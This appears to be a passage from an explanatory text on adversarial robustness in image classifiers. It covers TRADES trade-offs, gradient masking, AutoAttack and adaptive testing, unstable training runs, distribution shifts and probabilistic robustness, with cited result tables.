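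Suppose that an attacker can change the answer on at least 60 per cent of inputs for every classifier with a clean error of 1 per cent. None of those classifiers can then have robust accuracy above 41 per cent. Accuracy therefore has to fall when every highly accurate classifier is this unstable, as in the example with the warden. It need not fall if a stable one exists, which is what Yang and colleagues argue for images. The inequality doesn't settle which case applies to a new task. (For one family of polynomial regressions, Bahmani derives a strength of attack beyond which robustness requires a significant loss of accuracy.)

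In image classification, much of the current loss in accuracy seems to come from networks generalising poorly from limited data. In CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8 per cent of its training images and 93.5 per cent of them when they were attacked. On new images, the figures were 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, sometimes improved both. On images of house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7 per cent.

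The weight in TRADES, written *a* earlier, is supposed to let a builder trade clean accuracy for robustness. In the results below, also from Yang and colleagues, the trade is irregular. Each pair gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | Digits, smaller network | Digits, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 7.9 | 99.2 / 59.8 | 99.5 / 86.0 |
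| TRADES, *a* = 1 | 85.0 / 43.7 | 92.3 / 79.9 | 99.3 / 96.6 | 99.6 / 98.1 |
| TRADES, *a* = 3 | 85.6 / 46.6 | 90.8 / 82.3 | 99.0 / 96.7 | 99.6 / 98.5 |
| TRADES, *a* = 6 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 88.9 / 82.1 | 97.5 / 93.7 | 99.6 / 98.7 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the loss in clean accuracy comes from switching from ordinary training to TRADES at its lowest weight. Raising the weight further reduces clean accuracy only slightly, whereas the same increase lowered it by about 4 points in the original TRADES experiment. On the ImageNet subset and the smaller digit network, raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowers both clean and robust accuracy. The larger digit network gains robustness with no visible loss of clean accuracy. A builder should therefore try several weights on the actual task and discard any setting that another beats on both measures.

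### When the attack is too weak

An attack can prove that a classifier fails on an input but not that it is safe there, because a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is NP-hard to compute exactly in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes.

That paper also uses networks that allow a guaranteed lower limit on robust accuracy. Their scores can't change by more than the distance the input moves. If the winning class leads by more than twice the distance the attacker may move the input, no permitted change can close the gap, so the answer is certified. If an attack fools a classifier on 40 per cent of inputs and certificates cover 35 per cent, the true robust accuracy is between 35 and 60 per cent.

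Without certificates, a builder has to measure robustness by attacking the model, so the result depends on the strength of the attack. A defence can accidentally disable the attack without protecting the model. The earlier closure model predicts a closure when 2 × snow + 1 × frost is positive. On a morning with readings (0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.8. An attacker who can lower each reading by 0.3 brings the score to −0.1 and changes the prediction.

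Suppose the company rounds each reading to the nearest tenth before using it. An attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the slope of the loss can lower both readings by 0.3 and fool the model every time. A gradient search that includes the rounding, started from a random point, succeeds only about once in 50 attempts. A tiny change in a reading almost never changes the rounded value, so the slope is zero and the search stays where it starts. A builder who ran only this second search might wrongly conclude that rounding protects the model.

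This failure is called *gradient masking*, and simple checks can help detect it. Before trusting the result, the builder should confirm that adding search steps and new starting points no longer reduces accuracy. Accuracy should also fall to almost nothing when the attacker may change the input without limit. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, since an unlimited attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

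AutoAttack makes some of these checks routine. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. Two are gradient searches that set their own step sizes, and a third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

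A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness in an unusual defence. *Adaptive testing* means designing an attack for a specific defence, with full knowledge of how it works, as the attacker who ignored the rounding did. Wang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks later defeated most of a group of earlier defences, including ones that cleaned up or randomised the input. A builder whose defence rounds, filters or randomises inputs should therefore treat AutoAttack as a minimum test and ask someone else to try to break the system.

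### When training itself hides the weakness

Gradient masking can appear even without an added step such as rounding. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 in runs that differed only in the random seed. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the runs.

| Run | Clean | Ten-step gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
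|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable run scores higher on both clean accuracy and the gradient attack, so a builder who compared the runs on those measures would choose it, although it is only half as robust under AutoAttack. TRADES trains a network to give similar predictions on clean and altered inputs. The unstable network seems to have done this by making the loss so uneven that the search used in training could no longer find damaging changes.

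Li, Liang and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under the gradient attack than under Square Attack.

| TRADES weight | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

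These runs used a learning rate of 0.1. With a rate of 0.01, batches of 128 and a weight of 3, none of the ten runs was unstable.

The same comparison makes a good test for any robust model. An attacker who can see inside the model has more information than one who sees only its outputs, so if an output-only attack does much better, the gradient attack has probably failed. Another test uses the slope of the loss where the search stopped to estimate how much further the loss would rise if the attacker followed that slope to the edge of the allowed changes. A value near zero suggests that the search had finished, while a large one suggests that it got stuck. Some unstable training runs recovered without help, but Li, Liang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the inputs when this value becomes too high during training.

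Their results also cast some doubt on the TRADES comparison above, which used a ten-step gradient attack and included a weight of 1. The problem was less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, and Yang and colleagues report that a second attack led to similar conclusions. AutoAttack figures for the same networks would be more convincing.

### Attacks and shifts outside the training set

When builders say that a model faces a new type of attack, they may mean either that the attacker searches differently within the same limits or that the attacker makes a change those limits did not allow.

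In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) say that models trained against projected gradient descent often resist that attack but do relatively poorly against others. They propose an extra training term that widens the gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the others, and report better results under several stronger attacks. If a new attack succeeds where earlier ones failed, within the same limits, the earlier estimate of robust accuracy was too high. Evaluators can test for this by keeping at least one attack out of training and tuning, then using it once at the end.

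Even a perfect search during training would not have covered changes outside the limits. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but where a black area meets a white one, it can change a colour value by its full range, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy under that limit and still fail when someone shifts or rotates the image. The builder should test such changes separately and report the results in the third part of the report, next to the results for the ordinary alternative. The ordinary alternative may do better on these tests, as it did on the new photographs in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison.

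Protection can also disappear when the same kind of shift becomes slightly stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained digit classifiers on clean images and images with a little random noise, then tested them on noisier images. For each training method, they kept the three models out of 20 that did best at a noise level of 0.32, where the full range of a pixel is 1. The table shows how those models performed at that level and the next two, 0.40 and 0.48.

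| Training method | Small network | ResNet-50, a much larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 / 47.7 / 26.5 | 97.4 / 84.0 / 54.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.0 / 50.3 / 29.9 | 82.4 / 53.1 / 30.5 |
| VREx, which evens out the loss across environments | 90.1 / 74.3 / 53.4 | 64.6 / 32.1 / 17.4 |
| Mixup, which blends training images | 93.2 / 84.1 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 49.2 / 26.6 |
| SD, which discourages extreme scores | 81.7 / 57.7 / 35.7 | 97.8 / 92.4 / 76.5 |

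Accuracy drops sharply at the first increase in most rows. Choosing the models by their score at 0.32 probably exaggerates the drop a little, because some of them will have scored well at that level by chance. The ranking also depends on the network. VREx beats ordinary training by 12 points at 0.32 in the small network and trails it by 33 in the large one.

Group DRO's weak results are unsurprising if its groups are the two training noise levels, because no mixture of those levels resembles the test data.

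Li, Hong and colleagues found that training on a strong shift sometimes protected against every milder shift, but sometimes helped little or even made performance under milder shifts worse. They also found that CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and text, could adapt very well to a new task and still lose a lot of accuracy under a mild shift that was rare in its pre-training data.

The test measures the robust system's performance at several strengths of shift or attack, including some below and some above the one the builder planned for, and plots the results beside the ordinary system's. A single average over all strengths can hide where protection fails.

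### Tolerating a small share of failures

*Probabilistic robustness*, which Alexander Robey and others developed in 2022, requires a system to withstand all but a small share, ρ, of the possible changes to an input, which may be all a builder needs. Hanselle and colleagues describe the method as replacing the worst loss over the allowed changes with a quantile of the losses, which gives a range of options between ordinary and adversarial training.

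On the earlier morning with readings (0.3, 0.2), now without rounding, the prediction changes only 0.7 per cent of the time if each reading shifts by a random amount of up to 0.3 in either direction. The model therefore counts as robust on this morning if ρ is 1 per cent, even though an attacker can fool it. This standard makes sense for faulty gauges but not for tampering, because an attacker can choose the errors that change the prediction.

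The difference between the effects of random and chosen changes grows with the number of inputs. In the earlier linear image classifier, an attacker could move the score by almost 1 with tiny shifts that all pushed it in the same direction. Random shifts of up to 8/255 typically move the score by about 0.01, because most of them cancel out. Random sampling would essentially never find the attacker's change, so a model could pass a random test with a very small ρ and still have no protection against an attack.

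Even a probabilistic claim of robustness requires enough samples. If a builder tries 300 random changes to an input and sees no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for that input is below about 1 per cent. Thirty trials without a failure would show only that it is below about 10 per cent, at the same confidence.

Hanselle and colleagues compared several kinds of robust training on image and reward-model tasks and found that the best choice depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data. Combinations of methods often outperformed the best single method. A builder should therefore decide how much weight to give ordinary performance, random errors and deliberate attacks before comparing methods, since the weighting can change which performs best.
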